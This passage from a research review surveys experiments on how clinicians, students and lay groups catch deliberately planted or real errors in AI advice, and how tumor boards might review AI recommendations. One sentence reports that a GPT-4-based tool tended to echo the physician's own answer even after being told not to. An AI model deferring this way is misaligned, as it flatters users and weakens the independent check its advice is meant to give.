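The French boards accepted roughly a fifth of the software's wrong proposals, and chose a treatment outside the guideline in about a third of the cases where the software was wrong. These errors were probably easier to recognize than a language model's. Accidental errors like these can't show how much of the failure the advice caused, because no board reviewed the same cases without it. Researchers can measure that by writing the wrong advice themselves and randomly assigning who sees it.

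## Experiments that give people wrong AI advice

When researchers plant errors in AI advice, they can directly measure how often reviewers catch them, because they know in advance which advice is wrong and can plant as many errors as they need.

A catch rate doesn't show how much harm the advice did, because some reviewers would have made the same mistake without it. Researchers can measure the harm by asking people for an answer before showing them the advice, or by comparing people who see the advice with people who don't. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses both methods. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines over-reliance as giving the right answer first, then changing it after seeing wrong advice. If the first answer matches the AI's, we can't tell whether the person relied on the AI. To illustrate the comparison between groups, suppose 30% of doctors choose a wrong treatment unaided,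 and 50% choose it when an AI recommends it. The catch rate is 50%, and the advice misled 29% of the doctors who would otherwise have avoided the mistake (20 of every 70).

Asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's advice may make them harder to mislead, as it may have done for the board in Mainz. Comparing separate groups avoids this problem but requires more participants.

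### Planted errors in ChatGPT's advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports an experiment that Qazi and colleagues ran in the summer of 2025. They gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. The physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations as well as their usual reference sources. Half were offered error-free recommendations for all six cases, while the other half were offered recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six.

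Three other physicians, who didn't know which advice each participant had received, scored the answers on the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. With error-free advice, participants scored 84.9% on average, and their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases. With partly wrong advice, the figures were 73.3% and 76.1%.

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the second group's cases came with good advice. If that group did as well on its good cases as the first group did, its first-choice diagnosis was right in about 62% of the cases with planted errors. Some of those correct diagnoses may have come from physicians who never read the errors rather than from physicians who caught them, since NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT.

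Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that wrong information from any source has this effect, so a physician might do just as badly after a wrong suggestion from a colleague. The trial can't rule this out, because nobody received the same errors from a human source. The reply affects whether to call the effect automation bias, but it matters less to a hospital that relies on physicians to stop wrong advice, since the physicians missed many of the errors whatever the effect is called.

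A more serious gap is that no group worked without AI. The 11.6-point difference therefore combines the harm of bad advice with the benefit of good advice. If physicians would have averaged 75% on their own, good advice raised their scores by ten points and the partly wrong advice lowered them by less than two. The researchers planned to quantify automation bias precisely, according to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?*, but that would have required a group without AI.

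### Biased models, with and without explanations

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), an American experiment, did measure how clinicians performed without AI. It tested 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

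According to The Hospitalist, the clinicians judged two cases without AI and then saw six with it. Three of the six came with predictions from a standard model and three from models the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps that explained the prediction by marking the parts of the X-ray that had influenced it.

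| AI advice | Accuracy compared with the 73.0% baseline |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows a heatmap in which a model predicting pneumonia had focused on the patient's bones instead of the lungs, because bone density indicates age. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected clinicians to notice this and ignore the prediction. Explanations like this recovered only 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so they may have helped a little but clearly didn't remove the problem.

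The biased advice mainly reduced specificity, meaning clinicians more often diagnosed conditions the patients didn't have. The losses were much larger than the gains from the standard model. If a hospital's AI behaved like the biased model in more than about a fifth of cases and like the standard model in the rest, clinicians who weren't shown explanations would do better with no AI.

These figures average over three diagnoses per patient, and a biased model may have been right about some of them, so they don't measure how often clinicians caught the model's errors. The clinicians also answered an online survey, so no patient depended on their answers. Radiologists might have understood the heatmaps better.

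Dratsch and colleagues found a much larger effect in mammography. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes their experiment, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for reporting how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed a new AI product had suggested a category for each image, but the researchers had simulated the AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

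Radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists chose correctly 19.8% of the time, moderately experienced ones 24.8%, and very experienced ones 45.5%.

A board might catch a treatment recommendation that plainly contradicts a guideline more easily than a wrong BI-RADS category. Choosing between two categories can be a matter of degree, so a suggestion has more room to influence the answer. But the ten correct suggestions at the start are realistic, because a board that has received good advice from a tool for weeks may also be less alert when it fails.

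Tumor boards mostly choose treatments, and an experiment on complex sepsis cases shows that AI advice can influence doctors' treatment choices. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), the rate at which physicians chose the plans that the AI mentioned rose from 8.0% when they did not see its advice to 26.8% when it recommended a treatment. The increase did not differ significantly between good and poor advice.

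Yet when the AI's recommendation was poor, the physicians also seemed more likely to choose a plan similar but not identical to it (38.8%, against 25.5% unaided), though this difference could be chance (P = 0.09). These partial changes helped preserve the quality of their decisions. When the AI listed options to consider or avoid instead of recommending one treatment, the results looked more like over-reliance. A study that records only whether a board accepted or rejected the advice would miss these differences.

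### How people can trust an AI too little and still follow its errors

The experiments so far suggest that clinicians trust AI too much, but Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that radiologists give it too little weight. They asked 227 radiologists to estimate the probability of abnormalities on chest X-rays, with and without an AI's estimates. The experiment also varied whether the radiologists saw the patient's clinical history. They measured accuracy as agreement with the combined judgment of five experienced chest radiologists.

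The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Radiologists who saw its estimates shifted their own estimates toward the AI's but didn't become more accurate on average. The clinical history, however, reduced the average distance from the reference standard by 4%.

To find out why the AI didn't help, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how radiologists combined its prediction with their own reading. They worked in odds, which are the probability that a condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent. Their preferred model is approximately

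$$\log(\text{final odds}) = 0.88\,\log(\text{own odds}) + 0.26\,\log(\text{AI factor})$$

The AI factor is how much the AI's prediction alone should multiply the odds. Someone who correctly combined two independent sources would give each a weight of 1. The radiologists gave their own reading a weight of nearly 1 and the AI's prediction a weight of about a quarter.

Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of pneumonia, and the AI's prediction should multiply the odds by 100. If the two judgments were independent, the correct new probability would be 96%. With the weights in the model, the radiologist's estimate rises only to 49%. That increase is too small if the patient has pneumonia, but if the AI is wrong, it could easily lead to unnecessary treatment.

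So the two findings don't conflict. Agarwal and colleagues compared radiologists with someone who makes the best possible use of the AI across all cases. The planted-error experiments cover only cases where the advice is wrong, and in those cases even a weight of 0.26 can do harm.

The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as evidence independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, they raised their own estimates on average, whereas someone who allowed for this overlap would have lowered them. AI advice worsened performance when the AI was uncertain and improved it when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, and these effects roughly canceled out.

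Agreement between the radiologist and the AI is therefore weaker confirmation for a board than it seems, because both may have misread the same shadow on the scan.

Changing how much people trust an AI doesn't solve the problem if they can't tell its good advice from its bad advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested several ways of presenting advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. With one interface, participants rejected 43.8% of the wrong advice and 32.2% of the right advice. With another, they rejected 35.4% of the wrong advice and 22.6% of the right advice. The second interface made people more willing to accept both right and wrong advice, but hardly any better at distinguishing between them.

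But the two rates don't always rise and fall together. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians trusted 23.9% of the wrong outputs from an AI that used tools and 27.4% of those from one that only reasoned. They distrusted 4.6% of the first system's right outputs and 52.9% of the second's. These figures come from how physicians ranked the outputs, not from treatment decisions, but they suggest that physicians can trust more of a system's correct advice without becoming much worse at rejecting its errors.

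### Groups of lay people with a mediocre algorithm

Most of these experiments tested people one at a time, but *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared individuals with groups. The participants were American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, who predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. They saw eight facts about each defendant and a yes-or-no prediction from COMPAS, a commercial algorithm that several American states have used.

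The researchers used COMPAS's real errors rather than planting their own, and identified them from records of what each defendant later did. They drew the test cases from a set of 30, of which COMPAS had predicted 56.7% correctly. Every participant first practiced on cases with feedback, which gave them a chance to learn that the algorithm was often wrong. They then judged six more defendants, either alone or in a group that had to agree on an answer in an online chat. There were 93 individuals and 92 groups, of which 49 had three members and 43 had two. Participants earned 40 cents for each correct answer.

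The table adds a row for people without AI. We can work out its first two figures from a separate pilot in which people judged the same 30 defendants unaided. The participants were right 47.5% of the time and agreed with COMPAS 42.3% of the time.

| | Rejected wrong predictions | Accepted right predictions | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals without AI (pilot) | 56%, had they seen them | 41%, had they seen them | 47.5% |
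| Individuals with AI | 47% | 63% | 55.3% |
| Groups with AI | 32% | 76% | 57.8% |

Groups followed the AI more often than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong. They accepted 68% of its wrong predictions, while individuals accepted 53%. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between groups and individuals (P = 0.45), because the extra correct predictions that groups accepted roughly offset the extra wrong ones.

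That balance depends on how often the AI is right. If it had been right 90% of the time and people had accepted and rejected its advice at the rates observed, groups would have been more accurate overall than individuals (72% versus 61%) while catching fewer of the AI's errors. A hospital that measures only the accuracy of its board's final decisions could therefore miss a fall in the share of AI errors the board catches.

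The researchers had no groups working without AI, so they couldn't measure how much the advice lowered the groups' performance. Some of the 68% may be cases the groups would have got wrong anyway.

### The AI as starting point and tiebreaker

Judging from the chat logs, groups may have followed COMPAS so often partly because many discussions began with its prediction. One group member opened by noting that the defendant had a single earlier offense, so the case could go either way, and that the machine had predicted another crime. The software encouraged this by automatically posting the prediction at the top of every chat. But individuals also saw the prediction before deciding, so seeing it first can't by itself explain the difference between groups and individuals.

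Groups also used the AI to settle disagreements. In one chat, one member leaned toward predicting another crime and a second disagreed. A third wrote, "Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine." The first member then said they would go along with the others.

A simple calculation shows how much tiebreaking could matter. Suppose each member judges the AI's advice independently and as well as the individuals did, pairs follow the AI when they disagree, and groups of three follow the majority. A pair then rejects wrong advice only if both members reject it, which happens 22% of the time (0.47 × 0.47). A group of three rejects it 46% of the time. Across the 43 pairs and 49 groups of three, 35% of the wrong advice would be rejected, compared with the actual 32%, and 77% of the right advice would be accepted, compared with the actual 76%.

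The close match shows that ties within pairs could account for nearly all of the difference, but it doesn't prove that they did. Real members influence each other, and the quoted tiebreak came from a discussion among three people. If ties were the cause, that would be reassuring for tumor boards, which have more members and a chair, and can order another test if they can't agree.

Some groups did overrule COMPAS, and when they were right to do so, they were more confident than individuals who did the same (4.09 versus 3.81 on a five-point scale). In the group that began by noting the defendant's single earlier offense, another member objected that it dated from the defendant's youth, and the rest agreed. Chiang and colleagues suggest that groups tend to accept the AI's advice when every member has only a weak opinion and reject it when one member is sure it is wrong. On a tumor board, that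 member might be the pathologist who has seen the tissue sample.

The researchers also tested whether groups with different ways of thinking relied less on the AI. Everyone had earlier judged eight defendants without AI, and the researchers used these answers to measure how much race and the seriousness of the charge affected each person's predictions. They called a group highly diverse if even its two most similar members leaned in opposing directions. Highly diverse groups agreed with COMPAS 60% of the time, while the other groups agreed with it 75% of the time (P = 0.03).

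However, the diverse groups weren't reliably more accurate. There were only 13 of them, and the researchers warn against drawing strong conclusions from the comparison. The result also fits poorly with the tiebreaker explanation, since people who think differently should disagree more often and need the AI to settle more ties.

Another experiment, *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), found that teams answering questions with AI help could be much harder to mislead. When a team's first answer was right, the AI misled the team only 1.7% of the time. Teams missed 3.9% of the chances to correct a wrong answer with the AI's help.

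The 1.7% isn't comparable with the 68% in Chiang and colleagues' experiment, because the 68% includes groups that would have been wrong without the AI. The teams also had their own initial answer to defend. But they gave up right answers more than 10% of the time when several AIs gave the same wrong answer. A hospital that shows its board matching recommendations from two language models could therefore make an error harder to catch, especially if both models were trained on similar text.

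### Second and third opinions on lung scans

AI advice can also change how often reviewers make the same mistakes as each other, and so how useful a second opinion is. He, Li and colleagues (2025) measured this in two field experiments at a teaching hospital in China, reported in *Predictive AI Can Support Human Learning while Preserving Error Diversity*. They taught medical students to judge whether nodules on lung scans were cancerous, with 336 students in the first experiment and 240 in the second.

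The reference standard was unusually good because tissue samples from surgery had confirmed the cancers, and the benign nodules had not changed significantly in three years of follow-up. The AI was right on 25 of the 30 test scans. It gave a probability of cancer, outlined the nodule and listed features such as its size.

In the first experiment, the researchers randomly varied whether students had the AI's help during a 25-minute training session, the test, both or neither. Students who had help only during the test rejected 67% of the AI's wrong predictions and 23% of its right ones. Students who had also trained with it rejected 65% and 16%. Training with the AI made students more willing to accept its right predictions but did not significantly change how often they accepted its wrong ones.

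These novices caught far more errors than the inexperienced radiologists in the mammogram study. The tasks may explain much of the difference, because the students made a yes-or-no choice and the AI gave a probability instead of a category. The AI's errors also came from only five scans, so a different five could have given a very different catch rate.

To estimate the value of further opinions, He and colleagues simulated committees of students who never met. They repeatedly drew three students at random and took their majority answer for a scan, which gives the same result as asking two people and calling in a third only if they disagree. They then compared the committees' accuracy with what it would have been if the members' errors had been independent.

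| AI help | One student | Committee of three | Committee if errors were independent | Cancers the committee missed | False alarms on benign nodules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 70% | 76% | 18% | 42% |
| In training only | 71% | 73% | 80% | 23% | 30% |
| During the test only | 75% | 83% | 85% | 22% | 13% |
| In both | 81% | 89% | 91% | 9% | 13% |

Using a committee added only two points to a student's accuracy without AI help during the test, but eight points with it. With AI help, committees also came within two points of the independent level. We would expect the opposite if everyone simply copied the AI.

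He and colleagues suggest that using the AI helped students develop their own ways of judging scans. Another explanation is that the students shared some wrong beliefs about what cancer looks like, and the AI corrected them on most of the scans where those beliefs misled them. Their remaining mistakes would then vary more from student to student. Specialists have fewer such beliefs to correct, so an AI's help may do less to make their mistakes independent of each other.

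The second experiment provides some evidence that the effect can last. Students who used the AI for the first 15 scans judged the last 15 without it. Committees of three such students were right on 93% of those last scans, compared with 82% for committees of students who had never had the AI's help. The helped committees were also closer to the independent level, three points below it compared with five for the other committees.

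The main weakness of these figures as evidence on error-catching is that they average over all 30 scans. The five scans where the AI was wrong matter most, and members could still be wrong together on those while making more independent errors on the other 25. If students who had help only during the test had made independent errors on the five scans, a committee would have caught about 75% of the AI's mistakes. If the whole two-point shortfall came from those five scans, it would have caught only about 62%, fewer than one student working alone. Separate committee results for the five scans would show which estimate is closer to the truth.

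The table also shows that committees with AI help only during the test missed slightly more cancers than committees without AI (22% against 18%). Overall accuracy hides this because the committees with AI help also raised far fewer false alarms. Only students who had the AI during both training and the test reduced both kinds of error.

### From online groups to tumor boards

Chiang and colleagues caution against applying their results to groups of experts who know each other. Their participants were anonymous lay people who met once, online, and all had the same eight facts. Tumor board members have years of training and each have different information about the patient.

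Expertise probably reduces over-reliance. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared practicing tutors with online lay participants on decisions about tutoring. When an AI labeled the answers wrongly, the tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the lay participants 75.5%. The two groups did not differ significantly without AI suggestions, so the tutors' advantage seems to have come from how they handled the AI's advice. But the tutors still had a high error rate, as did the very experienced radiologists who saw wrong suggestions.

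Reviewers' ability to tell right advice from wrong varies greatly between experiments. One rough measure of it is the catch rate minus the false rejection rate. This is zero for people who reject good and bad advice equally often, and 100 points for people who make no mistakes. The last row of the table covers the French boards that received wrong proposals from OncoDoc2 after data-entry errors.

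| Reviewers | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice rejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay groups, reoffending | 32% | 24% | 8 points |
| Lay individuals, reoffending | 47% | 37% | 10 points |
| Participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* | 35% to 44% | 23% to 32% | 12 to 13 points |
| Medical students, lung scans | 65% to 67% | 16% to 23% | 44 to 49 points |
| French breast cancer boards | 79% | 10% | 69 points |

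The tasks differ too much for this comparison to show which people are better at catching errors. Nobody can predict reoffending well from eight facts, so the lay groups had little basis for rejecting a wrong prediction. The French boards had only data-entry errors to catch, which were probably easier to spot. When evidence is limited, a board may perform more like the lay groups than its members' qualifications would suggest.

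Boards that see the AI's recommendation before they discuss a case will probably use it as a starting point too. Specialists can also be unsure, and a ready-made answer is attractive when they have only two minutes before the next case. Boards are less likely to use the AI as a tiebreaker in the same way, because a divided board will often follow its chair or the specialist whose field is at issue. Members may well cite the AI to support their side, though, as some of the lay participants did.

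Knowing each other can help or hinder board members in catching AI errors. They know whose judgment to trust on a scan, which the anonymous groups could not. But they also know who is senior, and rank may affect who is willing to contradict the AI. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) tested 35 trauma clinicians with a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time, with some recommendations made wrong intentionally. Twelve participants ignored its recommendations. A surgical resident, by contrast, expected to be "more afraid to go against what the AI says" in a real emergency, because they assumed its training reflected the best standard of care. A senior surgeon was also uncomfortable when the AI disagreed with a decision, and began to second-guess that decision.

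No experiment seems to have given a group of clinicians AI advice with planted errors, although an unpublished or little-known one may exist. The clinical experiments from 2025 and 2026 described here measured individuals' judgments, and the lung cancer committees were simulated. We have evidence that wrong advice misleads individual clinicians and that discussion can make lay groups follow it more often, but no direct measurement of how specialists respond to it when they discuss it as a group.

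## Tests of ways to improve panel review

A hospital that wants its board to catch more AI errors can change when members see the AI's advice, how they discuss it, which cases they discuss, or what other checks the advice goes through. Researchers have tested each of these changes in some form, but few of the tests involved a tumor board, and most measured overall accuracy instead of the share of AI errors caught.

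### Deciding before seeing the AI's advice

Panel members who settle on a plan before they see the AI's recommendation can't use that recommendation as their starting point. The board in Mainz worked this way and adopted none of the bad advice it saw, but nobody tested the same cases with the recommendation shown first.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared showing physicians an AI's analysis before and after they gave their own. The 70 American physicians worked alone and had an hour to diagnose up to six written cases with a customized version of GPT-4. Twenty-seven saw the AI's analysis first. The other 43 answered first using ordinary reference sources, then saw the AI's analysis and kept or revised their answers. In both groups, the AI could also point out where it disagreed with the physician and criticize each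 diagnosis.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians without AI (first answers of the group that decided first) | 75% |
| Physicians who decided first, after seeing the AI's analysis | 82% |
| Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The three-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). But physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher (interval 1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the part of the score most like a board's decision.

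This is weak evidence against deciding first. The AI was more accurate than the unaided physicians, so those who followed it more closely would score higher on average, even if they also followed it when it was wrong. The researchers planted no errors, so the trial can't show which order helps physicians catch more of the AI's errors.

When physicians decide before seeing the AI's analysis, there is a record of what the AI changed. After these physicians saw the analysis, their scores for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, stayed the same in 83 and fell in 12 (about 8%). The scores fell in those 12 cases even though the physicians had already committed to an answer and the researchers had reminded them that the AI could be wrong. Nearly all of these drops were one point out of four.

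Physicians who decided first spent 57 seconds longer per case, or 92 seconds excluding six who didn't follow the instructions. Many boards spend only two or three minutes on a patient. The AI also tended to repeat the physician's answer when it was given that answer first, sometimes even after the researchers had told it not to. A hospital can avoid this by running the software on the patient's file alone and holding back the result until the board has decided.

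### Warnings and checklists

Warning reviewers that an AI can be wrong takes almost no effort. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested warnings on students and online participants who pretended to be clinicians. Participants sorted images of tissue by whether dark or light cells were more common. An AI suggested an answer for 60 images and was wrong on ten, all with the same 60-to-40 mix of cells. The table gives the share of those ten images that people got wrong.

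| Experiment | Participants | AI, no warning | AI with warning | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 175 | 29% | 13% or 20% | not tested |
| 2 | 198 | 30% | 17% | not tested |
| 3 | 243 | 35% | 32% | 4% |

In the first experiment, the 13% figure is for people told that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, and the 20% figure is for people told that 80% were correct. The difference between the two groups wasn't statistically significant, although Vicente and Matute conclude that hospitals should emphasize the risk of error.

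The other two experiments gave people a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The warning seemed to work well in the second experiment, but the benefit nearly disappeared in the third, which used almost exactly the same procedure. In the pooled results, people followed about 32% of the wrong suggestions without the warning and 24% with it. Those who were warned made hardly any more mistakes on the images where the AI was right.

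The effect may have been weak partly because people already knew the AI made mistakes. In the first experiment, participants who were told nothing about its accuracy estimated its error rate at 22%, close to the true 17%, yet they still followed many of its errors. Board members probably also know that software can be wrong, but they need to know which recommendation is wrong.

Vicente and Matute also switched the AI off and had people continue alone. In the third experiment, people who had used it without a warning still misjudged 24% of the images with the troublesome mix. Those who had been warned misjudged 15%, and those who had never used the AI misjudged 6%. If the same happens to specialists, deciding first will protect a board less after months of using a tool, because members will have learned some of its errors.

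A checklist can direct reviewers to the places where errors are likely. *Development and validation of a checklist* tested one on medical physicists and residents, who looked for errors planted in software-generated radiotherapy plans. With the checklist, the share of physicists who noticed that the dose was too high or too low rose from 25% to 75%. The share who noticed a mismatch between the prescription and the tissue that should receive the dose rose from 50% to 100% among physicists, but only from 0% to 17% among residents.

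The checklist probably helped the physicists because they knew what a correct plan looked like and only needed a reminder to check. A board's checklist could include whether the patient has had radiotherapy before and whether anyone present has recently seen them. Those questions take seconds to answer and cover information that boards often don't hear. A checklist won't help with errors its writers didn't foresee.

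### Arguing against the recommendation

A board could also appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the recommendation, whether or not that person believes it is wrong. According to earlier research cited in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024), objections are most persuasive when the speaker believes them, and people who play the role may worry about being accepted by the group. A language model in the role would not face that social risk.

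Chiang and colleagues tested such a model on online groups of lay people, who again predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend. Each person made a prediction, saw the AI's prediction, discussed the case with the group and then voted. The researchers had left Black defendants with few earlier crimes out of the AI's training data, so the AI was right about 66% of defendants overall but only 48% of that group.

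A chatbot argued against either the AI's prediction or the group's majority. It either asked critical questions only at the start of the discussion or kept replying throughout. Arguing against the majority made no significant difference. When the chatbot challenged the AI and kept replying, groups became significantly better at following the AI when it was right and overruling it when it was wrong.

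That improvement came mainly on the kinds of defendants the AI had trained on. On other defendants, the AI was little better than a coin toss, and the chatbot that only asked opening questions had a marginal effect, which was to make groups reject fewer of the AI's *correct* predictions. This is useful, but it doesn't mean the groups caught more errors. A board would most want help with unusual patients, and the experiment offers little for those cases.

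People who debated with the more active chatbot also rated their own performance and their group's teamwork lowest, although their groups performed best. A board might well drop a procedure that makes its members feel this way.

Other experiments studied groups with unequal power. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a junior member said an AI devil's advocate had made them feel less alone: "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion." Another thought it wasn't worth the effort if the outcome stayed the same. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) compared AI counterarguments with a system that reworded a low-power member's view and passed it on anonymously. The counterarguments improved the atmosphere, but the anonymous messages often made people feel less safe and less satisfied. A nurse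 who knows the decisive fact therefore may not be better off if software shares it for her.

None of these groups was a tumor board. On a board, the procedure would waste time, because if the AI is right about 90% of patients, the devil's advocate would argue against the right treatment for all of those patients. One extra minute per patient would add 40 minutes to a meeting that covers 40 patients. The board could use the procedure only when members' own plans differ from the AI's, but then it would never challenge an error that members and the AI share.

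### Training boards on cases with agreed answers

The group that compared boards on 50 mock cases also ran training programs for working molecular boards in Japan, together with the Japanese Society of Medical Oncology. Physician's Weekly quotes the researchers as finding that their program, described in *A Learning Program for Treatment Recommendations by Molecular Tumor Boards*, "significantly improved the quality of treatment recommendations." "Significantly" here normally means that the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance, not that it was large.

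The result is encouraging, but it concerns the boards' own recommendations, not their review of an AI's. A board that knows the right treatment can more easily notice a wrong one, but it may still defer to confident advice. Practice with an AI may not prevent this, since it didn't make the Chinese medical students noticeably better at rejecting wrong predictions.

Agreed answers are also worth learning only where the evidence behind them is good. For a planned test of the software QA Commons, Bando and colleagues set a reference level of 89% agreement with the expert consensus where the evidence is strong and 40% where it is weak. These figures came from discussions during the training program and with the health ministry.

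Training boards on the same list of agreed treatments that goes into software such as QA Commons creates another risk. A mistake in the list would appear in both the AI's recommendation and the board's own plan, so nobody would object.

A program to train boards to catch errors would show them AI recommendations, some of them wrong, and tell members immediately which errors they had missed. It would cost more than ordinary training because someone would have to write new cases as treatments and software change.

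### Fewer cases, with more time for each

If a smaller group or software handled the simple cases, the full board could spend longer on the others. Guy's and St Thomas', a hospital group in London, used Watson for Oncology to test this idea on past breast cancer cases.

*Augmentation of a minimal multidisciplinary tumor board with clinical decision support* (Ruta, Preininger and colleagues, 2021) covered 63 patients. Two pairs, each made up of a senior oncologist and a surgeon, chose treatments without knowing the other pair's or the full board's decisions. The four clinicians then agreed on the best plan where answers differed. Watson's options matched this consensus in 93.7% of cases and each pair's plans in 92.1%. The earlier decisions of the full board, which had at least 12 members, matched the consensus in 87.3%.

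The study does not show that two people review cases better than 12. The people in the pairs set the reference standard themselves and used current practice to judge decisions the board made in 2017 and 2018. The consensus group also had no radiologist, pathologist or nurse. If the full board departed from the usual plan because of something one of those members knew, the study could have counted that as the board's mistake.

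Martin, Ruta and colleagues extended the study to 213 patients in *Augmentation of a multidisciplinary team meeting with a clinical decision support system*. The two pairs matched the consensus on the general plan in 96% and 92% of cases, and on the specific treatment, such as the type of operation, in 93% and 82%. The researchers warn that relying on pairs to choose the specific treatment could cause unacceptable variation. The pairs could revise their decisions after seeing Watson's options, but one pair changed only one decision and the other only three.

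The researchers then looked for patients who could skip the board. They proposed sending a case straight to Watson if the cancer was stage I, or if it was stage II or III in a patient under 50 with certain receptor results. These rules covered 40% of patients. Watson's general plan matched the consensus for all of them, after the researchers counted some differences between American and British practice as matches.

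The perfect score is limited evidence because the researchers chose and tested the rules on the same 213 patients, and Watson had disagreed with the consensus on only 16 of them. About 86 patients met the rules. Even if these had been new patients, finding no errors among them would be consistent with a true error rate of up to about 4%.

The errors that would go unreviewed are mostly those the rules can't detect. If someone records the wrong stage, the patient's case may skip the meeting where a radiologist could have corrected it. The rules also leave out other illnesses, the patient's wishes and most of the history. The treating doctor might still notice such a problem, but the board was supposed to strengthen that single human check.

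Skipping simple cases may not free much time either. Suppose a board has 100 minutes for 40 patients, and the 12 simplest take a minute each. If the board skips those 12, the other 28 patients get about 3 minutes 34 seconds each instead of 3 minutes 9 seconds. Nobody has measured how many more errors a board catches with 25 extra seconds per patient.

We can still work out how much improvement would justify the change. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 400 are classed as simple cases and skip the board. The AI is wrong about 2% of those 400 and 15% of the other 600, which makes 8 and 90 errors. A board that would have caught 60% of all errors now misses about five that it would have caught among the simple cases. To make up for them, it would have to raise its catch rate on the other 90 errors from 60% to about 65%, which seems achievable. If the AI's error rate on the simple cases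 were 6%, the board would need to reach 76%, which does not.

Japan has already made a similar change for its molecular boards, which need about 35 hours of preparation for a typical weekly meeting, according to a survey. A faster review is now available when every recommended treatment has the strongest grade of evidence and nobody suspects an inherited cancer. Bando and colleagues describe this as a way to reduce the workload and give no figures on errors. The AI is probably most reliable on these cases, but the boards probably are too, so the faster route reduces review where it works best. It could also miss a patient whose family history suggests an inherited cancer but isn't in the file.

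### Using AI to check recommendations

A hospital could have a second AI check every recommendation before the board sees it, since software doesn't tire during a three-hour meeting. *OpenMTB-Audit* (Ashrafi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 500 invented lung cancer cases. The recommendation was sound in 200 cases, and the other 300 were split evenly among five kinds of problem. The checker had to label each recommendation as supported, partially supported, unsupported or impossible to judge from the information given.

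The researchers tested a program that followed fixed rules and two OpenAI models from 2024, which are well behind the best current models. The table shows how often the program and the larger model, GPT-4o, chose the correct label. GPT-4o's instructions included a checklist.

| Planted problem | GPT-4o | Rule-based program |
|---|---|---|
| Drug doesn't suit the mutation | 100% | 100% |
| Drug has support only in another type of cancer | 98% | 100% |
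| Mutation doesn't justify the treatment | 98% | 100% |
| Essential information is missing | 58% | 87% |
| Drug suits the mutation, but the advice omits an important caution | 0% | 93% |

GPT-4o was excellent at finding drug recommendations that contradicted the evidence, but specialists would have a good chance of noticing those too. It did badly when the patient was very frail or had already had many treatments. It should have labeled all 60 recommendations for these patients partially supported, but it approved 31 outright and called 29 unsupported. Boards also tend to hear little about a patient's fitness, so this checker would be least reliable on the errors a board most needs help catching.

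The rule-based program did much better, but the researchers built its rules and the test cases from the same evidence and definitions. It also failed to approve 16% of the 200 sound recommendations, and a board that gets too many false alarms may start to ignore them. When the researchers removed five genetic profiles from the program's database, it still flagged all the planted errors in the affected cases. But it labeled many sound recommendations as impossible to judge, and its accuracy on those cases fell to 48%.

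Two oncologists also labeled 50 of the cases. One agreed with the researchers' labels in all 50 and the other in 34. The second oncologist almost always agreed about unsupported drugs, but agreed about only one of the ten cases the researchers had labeled as lacking essential information. A hospital would have to settle what its doctors count as an error before it could judge whether a checker's alarms were correct.

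No board saw the checker's results in that study, or in *Agentic systems for breast cancer treatment recommendations* (Almeida, Borges and colleagues, 2026). In the second study, teams of AI agents wrote treatment advice for real patients from a clinic in Brazil, and one agent checked the facts before the system gave its final answer. An oncologist then tried to verify every claim in ten of these answers, all written by Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash.

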